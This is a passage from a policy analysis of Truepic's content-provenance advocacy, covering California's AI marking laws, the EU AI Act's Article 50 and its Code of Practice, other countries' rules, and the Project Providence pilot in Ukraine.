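The platform rule turns Ibrahim's "must not strip" into law, at least where keeping the data is technically feasible. It also gives AI companies a reason to use an open standard. By itself, SB 942 requires a hidden record that the provider's own tool can detect, so a company could arguably comply with a proprietary watermark. Under AB 853, platforms only have to look for data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA is the obvious candidate, though the law does not name it.

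The camera rule conflicts with Ibrahim's position that credentials on real photographs should be opt-in, because California will require camera makers to turn the record on by default and let users turn it off. Most people never change default settings, so this choice could determine whether most new photos carry a record. The rule may also be a problem for Apple, whose Reference Image mode is opt-in and does not use C2PA.

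Truepic's position on SB 942 and AB 853 is unclear. In an October 2024 post, published weeks after Newsom signed SB 942, Ibrahim did not name the law and referred only to "at least three other laws" on transparency in California. His statements to Congress all predate AB 853.

### Objections to mandates

Requiring people to label their speech raises First Amendment problems. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the House hearing that courts accept disclosure rules much more readily than outright restrictions, but not in every case. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election content. The judge found the law's required label for satire unreasonable because it could fill the whole screen and drown out the message.

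A 2023 federal bill, H.R. 5586, had a similar weakness. It would have required altered recordings to carry provenance technology, and recordings with both sound and pictures would also have needed a spoken statement describing the changes. California's newer laws are probably easier to defend than either of these, because a hidden record added by the AI tool doesn't change the speaker's message.

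The privacy objection is strongest for real photographs, since a provenance record could identify a witness to police abuse. California separates data about the system that made a file from data that could identify a person, and protects only the system data from removal. This follows Gregory's distinction between "how" a file was made and "who" made it, but when a record is created by default, users still have to know that it exists.

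Compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, so SB 942 exempts AI providers with fewer than a million monthly users. Anyone who wants a generator that doesn't mark its output can still turn to an exempt provider, though the rule for hosting sites partly closes this gap. Truepic has worked with Hugging Face, the largest such site, on tools that let users of open-source models add Content Credentials. A legal duty would make these tools more valuable, so Truepic also has a commercial interest here.

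Ben Colman objected that bad actors will ignore labeling rules, and no exemption or threshold solves that problem. Brookman conceded the point in his testimony and cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes labeling mandates partly for this reason. He still favored a mandate because it would bind companies that can be deterred and let platforms treat unmarked content with more caution. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, testified at the same hearing that signing content at creation is the only technique that works at the scale of the internet, although attackers will sometimes defeat it. Farid co-founded Fourandsix, a company that Truepic bought in 2018.

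Ibrahim made a similar argument to the House in 2023. He said that as more AI models adopt safeguards, bad actors increasingly have to use models that are harder to operate. That is a sound case for making deception harder, but it depends on the tools that don't mark their output staying harder to use. Doermann had told the same hearing that anyone could already download open-source software for making deepfakes and run it on an ordinary laptop.

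## The EU AI Act and policy in other countries

While Congress was still considering labeling bills, the European Union made marking compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes two duties relevant to Truepic's advocacy. Providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read and detect. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

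Both duties took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers had until December 2 to start marking the output of systems already on the market. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rules also bind providers based elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU, so they cover American companies that Congress has not regulated.

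Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to disclose it, but the company behind the tool still has to mark the file. Professional users have their own duty to disclose, which that hidden mark does not meet. People must be able to notice the disclosure without any special tool or action, so a Content Credential that viewers must tap to open would not be enough by itself. This requirement is stricter than Ibrahim's "nutrition label" model and reduces the risk, raised in the Feng study, that viewers overlook the icon.

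### What Truepic has said about Article 50

In his October 2024 survey of AI policy, Ibrahim wrote that Article 50 "advances the conversation around transparency". He considered the AI Act unusual because it imposed significant fines and compliance requirements on AI companies and platforms. The reference to platforms is misleading for Article 50, because a social network that only hosts other people's pictures has neither of the two duties.

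Ibrahim also missed the part of Article 50 that best supports his argument. It requires providers' technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as this is technically feasible. He had urged governments in 2023 to add this condition.

Two years later, Ibrahim reported that companies were applying Content Credentials to some AI outputs in response to the EU and California laws. He did not think this would stop bad actors, who can use free tools such as Heretic to remove a model's safeguards. He noted that people had downloaded Heretic's "decensored" models more than 13 million times. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that no longer refuses requests may still mark its output.

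### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 50 does not specify how to mark content. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, to give companies a practical way to comply. Companies that voluntarily sign the Code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to do so another way. The law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), maps the duties to the Code and to guidelines that the Commission issued on July 20.

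| Subject | What providers who sign must do | What the Code only encourages or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to most content | Keep fingerprints or logs of output |
| Provenance detail | Record whether AI generated or altered the content | Name the AI system, the company and the type of edit |
| Existing marks | Try to keep metadata marks on files that users feed into the AI system, and forbid users to remove marks | Preserve marks on any platform or search engine the company runs |
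| Detection | Offer a free tool that reads the company's own marks | Look for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks |
| Interoperability | Follow established standards for metadata now, and make watermark detection interoperable by February 2, 2027 | Help develop new standards |

The two layers match the combination that Ibrahim recommended in October 2024. The drafters chose both because no single technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements for most content that spreads online. Signatories' marking must withstand cropping, screenshots and someone filming a screen, as far as technically feasible. A Content Credential survives none of these by itself, so the watermark has to survive them. For plain text, which cannot carry metadata, the Code requires only a watermark, and it exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

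The Code is more demanding about watermarks than Truepic, which treats them as a backup for signed records. But it doesn't require the watermark to contain an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the credential, which is what makes the backup so useful to Truepic. The watermark only has to reveal that the company's AI generated or altered the content. If a platform discards the metadata, a viewer may still learn that AI was involved but lose the rest of the file's history.

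The required metadata is also minimal by Truepic's standards. Signatories must record that AI was involved, sign the record and, where possible, time-stamp it. A fuller account of a file's origin and edits is optional.

### C2PA's position under the Code

The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concluded that C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. That may be too strong, since the competing SEAL project also signs files. The Code still favors C2PA, because signatories have to follow established standards where these exist, and the drafters considered signed metadata the only kind of marking that already had them.

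According to CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, the Commission's guidelines confirm that companies may use any technology that enables them to comply with the law. CEPIC recommends that its members keep using IPTC's metadata fields to identify AI content, and mentions Content Credentials as a possible complement.

Formal recognition would strengthen C2PA's position. In 2024, Ibrahim expected the international standards body ISO to adopt the specification by 2025. In June 2026, the Code's drafters wrote that open marking standards from international and European bodies would still need further work. They also wanted existing metadata standards to convey richer information.

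### Interoperable watermarks

The deadline of February 2, 2027, could weaken Truepic's argument that watermarks fail whether the decoder is private or public. Under the Code, companies can adopt a common method for sending a file to the right detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the file that identifies the detector, or run a shared detection service. Each option would let outsiders check a proprietary watermark while its owner kept the decoder private.

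Attackers could still probe such a service by submitting altered files until one passes, much as Young and colleagues warned about public decoders. The Code encourages request limits as a defense. It also requires free public detection tools wherever the public may see the content, which means accepting some of this risk.

IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI company's system in turn. OpenAI's tool, for example, looks for both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark, but it is designed to identify only content made with OpenAI's products. Companies that use the same watermarking technology therefore don't necessarily share a detector.

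If the Code fixes this, Truepic will have less reason to call watermarks closed systems. It could still argue that a detector's result gives much less information than a provenance record. The Code's interoperability rules are meant to help detect AI content, which is narrower than Truepic's goal of a chain of custody.

### Gaps in the EU rules

For Truepic, the largest gap in Article 50 is that it covers only AI-generated or altered content. It does nothing to encourage signing in cameras, which has been Truepic's focus since its founding. Even the Code's rule on existing marks may not protect a genuine photo's credential when someone edits the photo with AI, because the glossary defines marking as something added to AI-generated or altered content.

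Ibrahim most wanted a strong rule on preserving marks on AI content, but the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to do so. California, by contrast, will ban stripping the marks starting in January 2027.

Open-source models also get lighter treatment. Their developers only have to tell users that removing marks is bad practice, and need not prohibit it in the license. A prohibition would probably do little to stop a determined forger, but the lighter requirement leaves the problem that Ibrahim raised in 2026 largely unsolved.

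The Code supports Truepic's skepticism about detection that doesn't rely on marks. Its drafters judged that this "forensic" detection was not mature enough to meet the legal requirements, but they allowed companies to offer it for files that have lost their marks and to restrict the results to verified experts.

### Truepic's part in the EU process

The overlap between the Code and Truepic's position does not show that Truepic shaped the Code, and there is little public record of the company's direct engagement. No response from Truepic to the Commission's consultations is readily available. It is also unclear whether the company has joined the EU Transparency Register, a database of organizations that seek to influence EU policy.

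Developers of marking tools took part in the first working groups on the Code, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). It is unclear whether Truepic or C2PA was among them, but this can be checked in the Commission's downloadable participant list.

The involvement of other provenance supporters is better documented. WITNESS (2026) commented on the first draft as a member of both working groups. Adobe had already promoted Content Credentials under a separate EU code on disinformation. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has published a case study of Truepic's work, made recommendations for the new Code, so Truepic's ideas may have reached the drafters indirectly. The Commission could also draw on a technical study it published, which reviewed content credentials, cryptographic signatures and watermarks as ways to comply with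 Article 50 (European Commission, 2026).

By November 18, 2026, 103 organizations had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers, according to the European Commission's signatory list (2026). Truepic is not listed under either section. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which sit on C2PA's steering committee with Truepic, signed the provider section. Meta also signed it, although Partnership on AI had noted Meta's absence from a similar effort.

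Truepic's absence from the list of signatories is not evidence of opposition. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that makers of marking and detection tools may sign the provider section, although the marking duty does not bind them directly. Adobe is also missing from the list, although it helped found C2PA, has its own AI image generator and clearly supports Content Credentials.

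Truepic can also benefit without signing. The Code lets AI companies buy their marking from specialist suppliers, and OpenAI's signatures already relied on Truepic's certificate authority in 2024. But by not signing, Truepic misses the invitation signatories receive to join task forces on implementing the Code, including one that will work on interoperability, the subject Truepic cares about most.

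### The UK, Australia, China and the UN

Ibrahim's 2024 survey also covered jurisdictions beyond the United States and the EU. Citing research by Global Counsel, a consultancy, he reported a 75% increase in legislative and industry initiatives on provenance, watermarking and related subjects across 17 jurisdictions. He saw this as "a global consensus" that transparency is critical. But he didn't give the starting number or the period of the increase, and the count mixes laws with voluntary schemes. It also combines provenance with watermarking, although Ibrahim complained in the same post about people who confuse the two. The figures suggest growing interest in marking content, but not necessarily in the kind of marking Truepic prefers.

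He predicted that the UK's Online Safety Act would create a framework in which transparency and authenticity become "foundational for future legislation". The Act deals mainly with how platforms handle illegal material and protect children, and does not require provenance records.

Australia offered Truepic's standard more direct support. Ibrahim quoted the country's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which advises organizations to "consider implementing or obtaining systems that comply" with C2PA's specification but imposes no duty. Ibrahim also cited proposals for mandatory rules, which would have mattered more, but the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

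China has made marking AI-generated content compulsory, but it does not use C2PA. The labeling clause is in Article 12 of its generative AI rules, though Ibrahim attributed it to Article 9. Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible labels on much AI content and hidden labels in file metadata, under a Chinese national standard. Companies that serve both China and the West may therefore have to write two kinds of record, the fragmentation Truepic wants to avoid.

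Ibrahim also cited a UN General Assembly resolution that he said urged member states to adopt transparency measures in their AI regulation. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

### Project Providence in Ukraine

Most of these policies concern AI output, but Project Providence, the foreign example Truepic presented to US lawmakers, concerned real photographs. Truepic (2023) announced the project, a pilot with Microsoft, in March 2023. It combined Truepic's camera software with Microsoft's cloud platform to preserve a record of each image's origin from capture through storage to display. Its first users were documenting damage to Ukraine's cultural heritage.

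In his Senate forum statement that November, Ibrahim wrote that the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian group working with the US aid agency USAID, had documented the destruction of more than 600 heritage sites over the previous year. According to the group, prosecutors had opened at least 10 investigations using the images. Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery* refers to more than 500 attacks. The figures may be compatible, since one is a count of sites and the other a count of attacks.

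The account of the investigations comes from the group that used the system, not from prosecutors. Opening an investigation also requires meeting a much lower standard than getting a photo accepted as evidence in court.

The project shows that people can use secure capture in a war zone, where photographing a site again may be dangerous or impossible. It is a poorer test of provenance on the open internet, because one organization took the pictures with a chosen camera app and stored them on a platform built to keep their records. Truepic's insurance customers work in much the same way.
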